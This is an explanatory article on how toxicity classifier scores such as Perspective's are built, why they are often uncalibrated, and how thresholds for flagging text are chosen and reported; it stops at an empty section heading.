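# Choosing and reporting thresholds for toxicity scores

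## What a toxicity score is and what a threshold does to it

A toxicity classifier is a program that takes a piece of text and returns a toxicity score, a number between 0 and 1. A higher score means the program estimates that people are more likely to find the text toxic. The most widely used definition of "toxic" comes from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* applies the word to comments that are rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and that would probably make someone leave the conversation.

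News sites use these programs to moderate comment sections. Social scientists use them to measure hostility online, and AI developers use them to clean training text and test language models. Many of these uses need a yes-or-no answer, but the classifier outputs a number, so the user picks a threshold, also called a cutoff. A text counts as toxic if its score is at or above the threshold.

### From human labels to a score

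Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) described the usual procedure in detail in *Ex Machina*, a study of personal attacks on the discussion pages of English Wikipedia. Those pages held 63 million comments, far too many for people to read. They took 115,737 of the comments and had at least ten crowd-workers judge whether each one contained a personal attack or harassment. The workers often disagreed. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.45, which is ordinary for this kind of task.

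There are two common ways to combine the ten judgements into one training label. If seven of ten workers call a comment an attack, the label can be 1, because the majority said yes, or 0.7, the share who said yes. Wulczyn and colleagues tried both and pointed out that the choice changes what the score means. A classifier trained on shares predicts the fraction of people who would call a comment an attack, while one trained on majority labels predicts the chance that most people would. If 60% of a large crowd would call a comment an attack, the ideal score is 0.6 with share labels and close to 1 with majority labels.

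During training, the program turns each text into numerical features (in the Wikipedia study, counts of short runs of characters or words), computes a score s from them, and adjusts its weights to reduce the gap between s and the label y. The usual measure of that gap is the cross-entropy, −[y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)]. For a group of texts that the program cannot distinguish, the average cross-entropy is lowest when s equals their average label. The score therefore looks like a probability, but it is at best a probability for texts like those in the training data.

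The training data can differ a lot from the texts a user wants to score. In a random sample of Wikipedia comments, a majority of raters judged only 0.9% to be attacks, which was too few for a model to learn much from. Wulczyn and colleagues therefore added comments that users had written around the time Wikipedia blocked them for attacks, and 16.9% of these were attacks. In the combined set, 11.7% of comments were attacks, about thirteen times the rate in the random sample.

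Jigsaw built its own classifier, Perspective, on the same general plan. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) reports that at least ten crowd-workers rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", without seeing the surrounding conversation, and that Jigsaw merged their ratings into a single label. ModsysML's *Google*, a third-party copy of Jigsaw's documentation, instead gives three to ten raters per comment, with a label of 0.6 if six out of ten called the comment toxic. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) reports that the training set had grown to 38 million records by 2022, and describes the output as a single value denoting "a toxicity probability".

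### From a score to a flagged rate

With a threshold of 0.7, a text that scores 0.71 is labeled toxic and one that scores 0.69 is not, while texts that score 0.71 and 0.99 get the same label. The flagged rate is the share of texts that score at or above the threshold. Raising the threshold can only lower this rate or leave it unchanged, so anyone who reports a flagged rate has partly determined it by choosing the threshold.

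An example with 1,000 comments shows how far the flagged rate can differ from the true rate. People would call 10 of the comments toxic, which is roughly the rate of attacks on Wikipedia. The other figures in the example are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Not toxic | 20 | 970 | 990 |
| Total | 28 | 972 | 1,000 |

Five quantities come out of this table:

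- Prevalence, the share of comments that are toxic by a stated human standard, is 10 in 1,000, or 1%.
- The flagged rate is 28 in 1,000, or 2.8%.
- The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of non-toxic comments that it flags: 20 of 990, or about 2%.
- Precision is the share of flagged comments that are toxic: 8 of 28, or 29%.

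This classifier catches most of the toxic comments and wrongly flags only one harmless comment in fifty. The flagged rate is still nearly three times the prevalence, and most of the flagged comments are harmless, simply because there are so many harmless comments to make mistakes on. In general:

flagged rate = prevalence × true positive rate + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

If we raise the threshold until the classifier flags 5 of the 10 toxic comments and 5 of the 990 others, the flagged rate drops to 1%, which equals the prevalence. The rate is correct even though the classifier misses half the toxic comments and half of those it flags are harmless, because the number of missed toxic comments equals the number of harmless ones flagged. This happens whenever precision equals recall. Wulczyn and colleagues relied on a similar balance because they wanted accurate rates of attack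 for whole groups of comments. They chose a threshold that balanced precision against recall, then checked the results for subgroups against crowd-workers' judgements. The same threshold would be much less suitable for a moderator, who has to act on each comment.

Precision also depends on how common toxic comments are in the corpus. Suppose we run the classifier in the table on a corpus where 17% of comments are toxic, as in the sample from blocked users, and its true and false positive rates stay the same. Out of 1,000 comments, it would flag about 136 toxic ones and 17 harmless ones, and precision would rise from 29% to 89% with no change to the classifier or the threshold.

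Severity is how bad a toxic text is, as distinct from how likely it is to be toxic. A mild insult that everyone recognises as an insult can score higher than a veiled threat that half the readers miss. Rieder and Skop state that Perspective's scores do not reflect severity. Jigsaw offers a separate "severe toxicity" score, but that too is a probability, in this case that readers would find the text very toxic.

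Scores are calibrated for a population of texts if 70% of the texts scored 0.7 are toxic, and likewise at every other score. A classifier can rank texts very well and still be poorly calibrated. The usual measure of ranking is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The best Wikipedia model reached an AUC of 96.6% in development tests. Halving every score leaves the AUC unchanged, but a threshold of 0.7 then flags nothing. A high AUC therefore does not show where to put the threshold. Poor calibration also occurs in practice. In *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) found that, on a set of tweets, the raw scores of Perspective and another widely used classifier aligned poorly with human evaluations.

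### The classifiers in use

Most research in this area uses Perspective, a free web service that Jigsaw launched in 2017. It takes a text and returns a toxicity score, along with scores for insult, threat, profanity, identity attack and a few other attributes. It covers 18 languages and handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Each site decides how to act on the scores. Rieder and Skop found that some publishers used them to warn commenters before they posted, while others used them to sort the queue for human moderators or to let low-scoring comments through without review. Jigsaw advised against fully automated moderation.

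Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that AI has evolved and that there is less demand for a standalone tool, and it rules out direct help with migration. After that date nobody can score new texts with Perspective or rescore old ones, so only the published literature and saved scores will remain. The largest public archive is probably the one that accompanies *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which holds scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets.

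Detoxify is the most widely used open alternative, and users can run it on their own machines. Laura Hanu built it at the company Unitary. Its three models were trained on data from three public competitions that Jigsaw ran between 2018 and 2020, so it inherits Jigsaw's labels and idea of toxicity. The multilingual model covers seven languages. The model card for Unitary's *unbiased-toxic-roberta* warns that the model will probably rate a comment containing swear words as toxic whatever its tone or intent, even if the comment is a self-deprecating joke.

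OpenAI's moderation endpoint is also a free web service, but it returns scores for thirteen categories instead of a single toxicity score. Harassment and hate are the categories closest to toxicity. The endpoint also returns yes-or-no flags, and a developer who relies on them is using thresholds that OpenAI chose. In the worked example in OpenAI's *Moderation*, a still from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, which is flagged, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which is not.

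OpenAI claims that its moderation scores are calibrated. *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) says the scores "more accurately represent the probability" of a policy violation. OpenAI's policies need not match a researcher's definition of toxicity, and the published support for the claim is thin. *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports how well the model separates harmful from harmless text in each category, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, where 1 is perfect, but it gives no calibration results. OpenAI also plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, and the guide warns that rules built on the scores may need recalibration.

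Guard models, the newest group, are language models trained to judge whether a user's request or a chatbot's reply is safe, usually across a much broader list of harms than toxicity. Two well-known ones, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, take the policy as part of the prompt. Hartmann and colleagues note that this leaves the definition of harm to whoever writes the prompt.

This generation of guard models still uses thresholds. *PGuard* (2026) describes a model with a separate threshold for each category of harm, set differently for requests and replies. *FlexGuard* (2026) has the model write out a numeric risk score, so that an operator can make moderation stricter or looser. Better models are also not automatically well calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compared guard models on F1, which combines precision and recall, and separately on how close their probabilities came to the human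 labels. Its own model, LLaDA-Guard, and the older WildGuard had almost the same F1 (84.91 and 84.83), but WildGuard's probabilities were clearly further from the labels.

Commercial services use different scales. To compare several of them, *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) converted Azure's whole numbers from 0 to 7, Google Model Armor's from 0 to 3 and LakeraGuard's five verbal levels into values between 0 and 1. On the converted scale, three of Azure's eight levels reach a threshold of 0.7, but only the top one of Google's four does.

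### Who depends on a threshold

A survey by Hartmann and colleagues gives the best picture of how researchers have used these scores. They searched three academic databases and found 768 records. After removing duplicates and irrelevant items, they read 397 papers for mentions of Perspective and found that 229 had used or studied it. They found another 12 by tracing the datasets they were archiving back to their original papers, for a total of 241.

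| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Baseline for judging other classifiers | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Studying online discourse | 50 |
| Filtering training data | 29 |
| Critique of Perspective itself | 18 |

The first author alone sorted all the papers by hand, mostly from the passages around each mention of the tool. A language model repeated the sorting as a check. Its labels matched the first author's 97.2% of the time on which papers belonged in the survey, but only 80.3% of the time on the type of use. The first author changed three labels after reviewing the disagreements. The total number of papers is therefore more reliable than the breakdown by type of use. The survey also leaves out publishers and platforms, which set thresholds too but rarely write papers about doing so.

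In the 140 papers that used Perspective as the measuring instrument (the middle three rows), the threshold can directly shape the finding. The share of hostile posts reported in a study of online discourse is a flagged rate, and so is how often a language model produces toxic text in a test. In filtering, the threshold determines which documents are left out of a language model's training data, and later users of the model cannot undo that choice. The threshold also matters in the 83 baseline papers, because a badly placed one lowers Perspective's F1 and makes a rival classifier look better than it is.

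Hartmann and colleagues describe splitting the score at a threshold as the normal practice, although a researcher can also use the scores as they are. They object to how researchers choose and report thresholds. They argue that the score is uncalibrated and "does not correspond to prevalence, severity, or annotator agreement", partly because Jigsaw scaled it against a reference set that was half toxic and half not. The guidance on thresholds had been validated only for particular corpora and tasks. For others, researchers chose a threshold study by study and often did not report it, though the survey does not count how often. If two papers with unreported thresholds find that 4% of posts on one forum and 2% on another are toxic, a reader cannot tell whether the forums differ or only the thresholds.

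## What a score of 0.7 means, and what it does not

Researchers and companies have described the toxicity score in several incompatible ways. They most often describe it as the share of readers who would call the text toxic. In ModsysML's copy of Jigsaw's documentation, a score of 0.9 means that nine out of ten people would consider the comment toxic. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz, 2024) calls the scores "roughly interpretable as the share of users" who would judge a message toxic, but the same sentence has the scale running from "non-toxic" to "highly toxic", which sounds more like a measure of how bad the message is.

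Other researchers treat the score as a measure of severity. Kumarswamy, Singhal and Nilizadeh (2025), in *Causal Insights into Parler's Content Moderation Shift*, studied 17 million posts on Parler, a social network that tightened its rules in 2021 after Apple and Google had removed it from their app stores. They write that a higher score indicates "more severity", but they also call the same numbers likelihood scores. Their method fits the severity reading better. They set every score below 0.5 to zero, kept the rest unchanged and averaged the results for each day, so a post that scores 0.9 counts almost twice as much as one that scores 0.5. If the scores were calibrated probabilities, there would be no reason to discard the lower ones. Kumarswamy and colleagues found that toxicity fell after the rule change, and they got the same results without the threshold. That finding therefore probably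 does not depend on the choice, although a claim that the remaining toxic posts had become milder would depend on it entirely.

A score can also be read as a measure of how sure the model is. The Jigsaw text that ModsysML copied suggests that a well-staffed publisher spend extra time on comments scoring between 0.3 and 0.7, because the model is uncertain about them. OpenAI's current guide likewise calls its category scores the "model's confidence". But an earlier version of the documentation, preserved in the forum thread *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, warned that the scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities". OpenAI reversed that position with its 2024 model and called the scores calibrated. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model* adds that thresholds chosen for one model should therefore work much the same on the next, which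 seems to conflict with the current guide's warning about recalibration.

Perspective's users disagree in the same way. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a widely used test of how often language models produce toxic text, argues that the score is a meaningful probability of toxicity because Jigsaw calibrates the model, and counts any text scoring above 0.5 as toxic. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues write in *Toxic Bias* (2023) that the score "does not have a meaning in absolute terms", although elsewhere in the paper they too call it an estimated probability. Conversation AI, the research effort behind Perspective, gave what may be the most modest description early on, saying only that the model scores a text by its similarity to comments that people have called toxic.

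### Why the score looks like a share of readers

The interpretation of a score as the share of readers who would call a comment toxic comes from the training labels, which record how many of a comment's three to ten raters called it toxic. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023), a study of German tweets, explains Perspective's output the same way. This interpretation fits comments in the training set, but nobody has rated a new text, so its score is an estimate based on similar comments.

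The labels themselves are rough, because with only three raters a label can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. A comment that exactly half the public considers toxic will get a label of 0.67 or 1 half of the time.

A score of 0.7 is ambiguous even if the model is perfectly trained. Suppose the model cannot distinguish between ten comments whose average label is 0.7. Each comment might divide readers seven to three, or all readers might agree that seven of the comments are toxic and three are not. The model scores all ten at 0.7 in both cases, because it is trained to match the average label. A majority vote would label all ten toxic in the first case but only seven in the second. A middling score can therefore mean that readers disagree, that the model lacks the information to decide, or some of both. Even a score of 0.5 doesn't necessarily indicate low confidence, since it may be a reliable prediction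 that the comment splits readers evenly.

*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) reports ratings that can be used to check directly whether Perspective's score is the share of readers who object to a comment. In a pilot, five people rated each comment in a sample of 80 from each tenth of the scale. If the score were that share, the overall verdict should change from "not toxic" to "toxic" at 0.5, but it changed at 0.7. Between 0.6 and 0.7 the verdict was still "not toxic", with 68.3% agreement among raters.

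Their main survey was much larger, with 17,280 American participants and 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. For content that Perspective rated 90% likely to be toxic, only 50% of the participants agreed. Some of that gap may come from the question, because participants used a five-point scale and Kumar and colleagues counted only "moderately toxic" or higher as agreement. Including "slightly toxic" would bring the figures closer together. The share of people who call a comment toxic therefore depends on who answers and how the question is put, and a single score cannot match every version of that share.

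### What the half-toxic reference set does

Jigsaw normalised the model's raw output before returning it as a score. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the reference set for this step was half toxic and half non-toxic, which matters a great deal for anyone who wants to read the score as a probability.

According to Vidgen and colleagues, the step was an isotonic regression. This method sorts the reference texts by the model's raw output and measures how often the texts in each stretch are toxic. It then fits a stepped curve that never falls, so a higher raw output can never lead to a lower final score. If the texts around some raw output are toxic 70% of the time, the curve converts that output to 0.7. Jigsaw did not publish the full details, but Vidgen and colleagues understood the main purpose to be keeping a cutoff of 0.8 useful for moderators when Jigsaw replaced the underlying model.

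*RealToxicityPrompts* is therefore right that the model was calibrated. But calibration is always relative to some population of texts, and Hartmann and colleagues point out that no real-world corpus resembles the reference set, which has one harmless text for every toxic one. If the scores are calibrated there, 70 of every 100 texts that score 0.7 are toxic and 30 are not. In a corpus where only 10% of texts are toxic, there are nine harmless texts for every toxic one, so for the same 70 toxic texts at that score there will be 270 harmless ones instead of 30. The chance that a text scoring 0.7 is toxic is then 70 in 340, or 21%.

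The general formula takes a few lines. Let *a* be the frequency with which toxic texts receive the score *s*, and *b* the frequency with which non-toxic texts receive it. In a set that is half toxic, the toxic share among texts scoring *s* is a / (a + b). Calibration on that set means that this share equals *s*, which gives

a / b = s / (1 − s)

In a corpus with prevalence π, toxic texts make up π of the total and non-toxic texts 1 − π. The probability that a text scoring *s* is toxic is therefore

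p = πa / (πa + (1 − π)b)

and dividing through by *b* and substituting the first equation gives

p = sπ / (sπ + (1 − s)(1 − π))

The same result is shorter in odds: p / (1 − p) = [s / (1 − s)] × [π / (1 − π)]. The first bracket comes from the score and measures the strength of the evidence from the text. The second reflects how common toxic texts are in the corpus, which the user has to supply because the classifier has no information about it.

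| Score | Half toxic | 10% toxic | 2% toxic | 1% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Each entry is the probability that a text with that score is toxic. At 2% prevalence, 19 out of 20 texts that score 0.7 are harmless. Setting p above one half in the formula and simplifying shows that a text is more likely to be toxic than harmless only when its score exceeds 1 − π. That threshold is 0.9 at 10% prevalence, 0.98 at 2%, and 0.991 at 0.9%, the rate of personal attacks in the random sample of Wikipedia comments.

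These figures are for texts at a single score. A threshold of 0.7 also includes texts that score higher, such as 0.8 or 0.95, so its precision is higher than the 0.21 or 0.05 in the table. How much higher depends on how the scores in the corpus are distributed.

### When the formula holds

The derivation assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same from one corpus to another. Toxic texts in the new corpus must score as toxic texts did in the reference set, and harmless texts as harmless texts did. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) calls this assumption stable class-conditional densities. It would fail on a forum where friends swear at each other amiably, because harmless texts there would score higher than usual, and a text scoring 0.7 would be even less likely to be toxic than the formula gives. It would also fail on a forum where people have learned to phrase their abuse politely.

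Wu and Resnick connect the assumption to cause and effect. A buyer decides not to recommend a product and then writes a review to match, so the opinion produces the words. If more buyers turn against the product, there will be more negative reviews, but positive and negative reviews will each read much as before. The class-conditional densities then stay stable, and the formula applies.

The causation can also run the other way, from text to label. When other shoppers judge whether a review is helpful, they read it first and then decide. Toxicity labelling looks closer to this case, since raters also read a comment before judging it. The natural assumption then is that the calibration curve is stable, so that texts scoring 0.7 are toxic equally often in every corpus. If that were so, the prevalence correction would be a mistake, and 70% of texts scoring 0.7 would be toxic in any corpus.

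Wu and Resnick show that the curve can change between corpora even when the words produce the label. Two kinds of text can receive the same score, one usually toxic and the other usually not. For example, a tweet with a deliberate insult and a tweet with a casual swear word might both score 0.7. The proportions of the two vary between communities, and if casual swearing is more common in a new corpus, a tweet that scores 0.7 there is less likely to be toxic.

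Measurements on real comments rule out the simple version of the stable-curve view. Wu and Resnick collected comments on news stories from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube in August 2021 and had crowd-workers label about 1,150 from each platform. Five workers judged each comment using Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, and the majority decided its label. On all three platforms, the share of comments labeled toxic was lower than the score across the whole range of scores. For example, fewer than half of the comments that scored 0.5 were labeled toxic.

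A YouTube comment that scored 0.5 was more likely to be toxic than a Reddit or Twitter comment with the same score. YouTube also had the highest estimated prevalence of toxicity in the following year, at about 13%, compared with 9% on Twitter and 8% on Reddit. This fits the formula, which predicts that comments with a given score are more likely to be toxic when the corpus contains more toxicity. It is only weak support for the formula, though, because the prevalence estimates are partly based on the same calibration curves.

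Wu and Resnick also noticed that Perspective began to return much lower scores for many comments in May 2022. The probability corresponding to any given score therefore rose, though it stayed below the score itself. If the normalisation step was meant to keep the scale steady across updates, it did not work that time.

The formula is best used to judge the direction and rough size of the error. It shows why a score of 0.7 usually overstates the probability of toxicity in ordinary corpora, where toxic texts are a small minority. Finding the actual probability in a particular corpus requires labeling texts from it.

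### The election tweets

Vidgen and colleagues did that labelling for a large political dataset, and their paper clearly shows how far a raw score can be from a probability. They collected all 8.93 million tweets that mentioned or replied to the 2,620 candidates on Twitter in the weeks before the UK general election of June 2017. They scored the tweets with Perspective and sampled 50 from each 0.05-wide band of the scale, for a total of 1,000. A random sample would have consisted almost entirely of low-scoring tweets and revealed little about the range where people set thresholds.

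Sampling by score in this way changes how many tweets there are at each score, but it does not distort the calibration curve, which depends only on how often tweets at a given score are toxic.

Five annotators each judged every tweet. Each had spent at least six weeks labelling hateful content for other projects and received another two weeks of training. They did not see the scores, and the tweets came in random order. Their only guidance on the meaning of "toxic" was Jigsaw's one-sentence definition. They still disagreed a good deal. The strictest annotator found 103 toxic tweets in the thousand, and the most lenient found 12. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters, was 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

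Those counts show that the raw scores were not probabilities. Scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 average about 0.5, so if they were calibrated, roughly 500 tweets in this sample would be toxic. No annotator found even a quarter of that number. Perspective still ranked the tweets well, with an AUC of 0.899 against the majority vote of the five annotators.

To recalibrate the scores, Vidgen and colleagues fitted two curves that convert a raw score into an estimated probability. One was an isotonic regression, the same type of method that Jigsaw used, but fitted to tweets from the corpus under study. The other was a spline, a smooth flexible curve, fitted with Bayesian statistics in the program Stan. The two gave similar results. Isotonic regression is quicker to set up, but Vidgen and colleagues preferred the spline because it is smooth and because the Bayesian method produces a range of plausible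 curves, which shows how uncertain the estimates are, given the labels.

On the fitted curve, a Perspective score of 0.7 corresponded to a probability of about 0.2. Separate curves for each of the five annotators also all lay well below the raw scores, so the overestimate did not depend on whose judgement was used.

The observed probability of 0.2 is almost exactly what the half-toxic formula gives for a corpus with 10% prevalence. This match doesn't confirm the formula, because Vidgen and colleagues did not estimate the prevalence across all 8.93 million tweets. Only 10 of the 3,700 tweets sent to one candidate, Ivan Lewis, scored above 0.7, which hints that the prevalence was much lower than 10%. If it was 1% or 2%, the formula would give a probability of 0.05 or less, at most a quarter of the observed value. Where the formula and direct labelling disagree, direct labelling is the better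 guide.

The recalibrated probabilities were far more accurate than the raw scores. Vidgen and colleagues fitted a curve on 80% of the labelled tweets and tested it on the rest. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better. On this sample, the raw scores had a Brier score of 0.25, the same as giving every tweet a probability of 0.5, and the recalibrated probabilities had a score of 0.06.

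The 0.06 also needs a little caution, because toxic tweets were rare in the sample and giving every tweet the same low probability would score well. If 7% of the test tweets were toxic, for instance, a flat guess of 7% would get about 0.065. Most of the improvement probably came from lowering the scores to a realistic level. The improvement does not show that the curve is accurate at each point. The curve was least certain roughly between 0.5 and 0.8, where the annotators disagreed most and where many users set their threshold.

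Labelling more tweets narrowed the uncertainty, but the gains were slowing by 1,000 tweets, and Vidgen and colleagues suggest concentrating extra labels where the curve is uncertain. They repeated the exercise on another classifier, Davidson and colleagues' hate speech model, with a separate sample of 1,000 tweets and five other annotators. That model ranked its tweets less well, with an AUC of 0.745. Its recalibrated probability never rose above 0.4, so no threshold could have selected a mostly hateful set of these tweets.

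Vidgen and colleagues plotted when Ivan Lewis, a candidate, received toxic tweets during the campaign. A threshold of 0.8 identified 2 such tweets and 0.7 identified 10, and the plots gave very different impressions of when the abuse happened. For Diane Abbott, another candidate, who received 126,000 tweets, a threshold of 0.8 produced much the same timeline as the recalibrated probabilities. The choice of threshold matters most for small groups and short periods, where a handful of tweets near the threshold can make up the entire result.

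Their alternative was to drop the threshold and add up probabilities. Fifty tweets with a probability of 0.2 each should contain about ten toxic ones. This works only after recalibration. If all of Lewis's 3,700 tweets had a raw score of 0.05, adding up the raw scores would give 185 toxic tweets, even if none were toxic.

### Ranking texts is safer than averaging their scores

Vidgen and colleagues say that toxicity scores are usually ordinal but not interval. On an ordinal scale, only the order matters. Finishing places in a race, for example, show that the runner in second was faster than the one in fourth, but not by how much. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences represent equal amounts. Vidgen and colleagues also want a score of 0.8 to mean twice the probability of 0.4. Strictly, that requires an interval scale that also has a true zero, as length and weight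 do. A calibrated probability has all of these properties.

Under the half-toxic formula, equal steps in the raw score can correspond to very different changes in the probability of toxicity. At 10% prevalence, the probability rises from 0.10 to 0.14 when the score goes from 0.5 to 0.6. It rises from 0.31 to 0.50 when the score goes from 0.8 to 0.9, an increase more than four times as large.

Ranking users by their average raw score can therefore put them in the wrong order. Suppose one user writes two comments that both score 0.5, and another writes two that score 0.05 and 0.9. The first user has the higher average, 0.5 against 0.475, but at 10% prevalence the expected number of toxic comments is 0.2 for the first user and about 0.5 for the second.

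Some analyses are safe on an ordinal scale because they use only the order of the scores. These include sorting comments for a moderator, splitting them at a threshold, and computing medians or rank correlations. Mean scores, differences between means and statements such as "toxicity rose by 30%" depend on more than order when they are based on raw scores. Such results may still be right, particularly when two groups differ greatly over the whole range, but the numbers have no fixed unit.

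Recalibration converts raw scores into probabilities. If the calibration curve always rises, the texts stay in the same order, and every threshold on the raw score has an equivalent probability threshold that flags the same texts. On the election tweets, a raw threshold of 0.7 is equivalent to a probability threshold of about 0.2. Recalibration does not make the classifier any better at telling toxic texts from harmless ones, but it lets a user see how likely a text at the threshold is to be toxic.

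### Probability and severity

Even a perfectly calibrated score would not measure how bad a text is. Google Cloud's *Moderate text*, the guide to a commercial moderation service, states that the service's "confidence score" reflects whether a text belongs to a category, not how severe the harm is. In the guide's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher score for being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", though a reader might well consider the second sentence more severe.

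Severe comments do tend to score high, because extreme abuse is often easy to recognise and nearly everyone calls it toxic. The Parler study's interpretation of scores as severity is therefore understandable. But because Jigsaw merged its raters' graded answers into a single label, a comment that everyone found slightly toxic and one that everyone found appalling could both score near 1.

Some systems return severity as a separate number. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes filters for the output of Gemini models that give each response two scores in each of four categories, one for the probability of harm and one for its severity. In one sample output, a response scores 0.95 for the probability that its content is dangerous and 0.43 for severity, which the filter rates as medium.

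Whether these filters consider severity depends on how an operator sets them up. By default, the programming interface blocks a response if either the probability or the severity score reaches the chosen level, while Google's web console uses only the probability. The interface's most lenient blocking threshold, "only high", would therefore block a response with a low probability and a high severity, but the equivalent console setting would allow it.

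AWS, Amazon's cloud service, instead reports severity. Its *Score definitions* describes a score with six possible values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and says that it is a property of the content, not the model's certainty. No content can score 0.7 on this scale, so a threshold of 0.7 has the same effect as one of 0.8. AWS explains severity as how strongly the content matches the criteria for a category such as insults or violence, which is closer to how typical the content is of that category than to how harmful it is. "You are an idiot" matches the criteria for an insult about as strongly as any text could, yet few people would call it a grave insult.

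Neither Google nor AWS reports in these documents how closely the severity scores follow human judgements of harm, and the name alone is not a reason to trust them. A severity score needs a definition of what makes one toxic text worse than another, such as the fear it would cause its target or the violence it calls for. People then have to rate texts on that definition and agree reasonably well. They may not, since trained annotators reach a kappa of only 0.37 on whether a tweet is toxic at all.

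Severity scores should be compared with human severity ratings only on texts that people already agree are toxic. If harmless texts are included, even a plain toxicity score will appear to track severity, because harmless texts have low scores and low severity ratings. A harder and more useful test takes toxic texts with about the same probability score and checks whether people rate those with higher severity scores as worse. Averaging severity scores also requires evidence that equal steps represent similar amounts of added harm, so that going from 0.2 to 0.4 adds about as much as going from 0.8 to 1.

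Kumarswamy and colleagues checked their Parler scores by hand. Two coders labelled 200 posts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.7, but this kind of kappa measures agreement on categories, so it doesn't support reading the score as a measure of how toxic a post is. For a researcher who wants to know whether abuse has become more severe, not just more frequent, the most direct method is to sample toxic texts from each period and have people rate their severity without telling them the scores or dates.

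## The published advice on thresholds and what it rests on

Most advice on toxicity thresholds comes from the makers of classifiers and of software built on them. Jigsaw wrote the most detailed guidance, which ModsysML copied. The copy is consistent with other researchers' accounts of the original. For example, *Digital Guardians* (2025), a study of hate speech in German newspaper comments, cites Jigsaw as recommending thresholds of 0.7 to 0.9 for research, adjusted to the application.

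Coral, a comment system for news sites, scores comments with Perspective and comes with a default threshold. Detoxify's maintainers answered a user's question about thresholds on GitHub. Unitary wrote the guide *How to select thresholds* for customers of its moderation product. OpenDCAI offers a data-cleaning tool that filters text by Perspective score.

| Source | Threshold | Stated use | Stated reason |
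|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw | 0.7 or 0.9 | Social science research on harassment | Similar to typical moderation |
| Jigsaw | 0.9 or 0.95 | Filtering toxic text out of machine learning data | Low thresholds increase the potential for bias |
| Jigsaw | 0.7 | Studying the false positives of a model | None |
| Jigsaw | 0.9 | Selecting comments for a small team to review | These are the likeliest to be toxic |
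| Jigsaw | 0.3 to 0.7 | Extra attention from a large team | The model is uncertain here |
| Coral | 0.8 | Warning commenters and stopping comments | None |
| Detoxify maintainers | 0.7 | A starting point | None; depends on the use and on tolerance for each error |
| Unitary | Set one per class | Any | Scores are uncalibrated |
| Unitary | 0.9 for "toxic", 0.6 for "obscene" | Users who set no threshold of their own | Best F1 on internal data |
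| OpenDCAI | 0.5 | Filtering text | None |

The reason for Jigsaw's advice on filtering is that Perspective sometimes gives higher scores to comments containing words such as "muslim" or "gay", because abusive comments in its training data use those words so often. A low threshold therefore removes many harmless texts about these groups from a language model's training data. A threshold of 0.9 or 0.95 should keep more of them, but Jigsaw gives no figures for how many. OpenDCAI's filter discards everything above 0.5.

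The advice for moderators depends on staffing. A platform with few moderators might publish everything below 0.9 and hold the rest for review. The band from 0.3 to 0.7, meant for publishers with large teams, captures the uncertain comments only if about half of all comments are toxic, as in the set Jigsaw used to scale the scores. On a site where 10% of comments are toxic, the half-toxic formula gives a comment scoring 0.3 a 5% chance of being toxic, and one scoring 0.7 a 21% chance. Comments with a 30% to 70% chance of being toxic score between about 0.79 and 0.95. The 0.9 threshold works better on such a site because a comment with that score has a 50% chance of being toxic.

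Coral's documentation describes two different consequences for a comment that scores above 0.8. According to the user guide, the commenter can revise the comment, and it goes to a moderator only if the new version still scores too high. According to the configuration page, the system rejects the comment. The same threshold is unlikely to suit both, because a mistaken rejection removes a legitimate comment, while a mistaken warning takes only a little of the commenter's time. The user guide also dates from when Perspective handled only English, and Jigsaw has since replaced the model.

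Unitary gives the soundest advice in the table. It tells customers not to rely on its default numbers, because a score of 0.5 might mean 20% confidence for one class and 70% for another. It tells them to label a representative sample of their own content, try thresholds in steps of 0.01 and keep the one that does best on the measure they care about. Customers without labels can sort their content by score and look for the score above which most of it is harmful.

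Unitary's default thresholds run from 0.318 for over-18 content to 0.990 for swastikas. Some classes have two thresholds: a "high recall" one for finding content to check and a "high precision" one for automatic decisions. For hate speech and hate symbols in images, the high-recall threshold is 0.08 and the high-precision threshold is 0.59. In two other image classes, the high-recall threshold is the higher one. Raising a threshold cannot increase recall, so those numbers may be in the wrong columns and are worth checking before use.

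### How suggestions became recommendations

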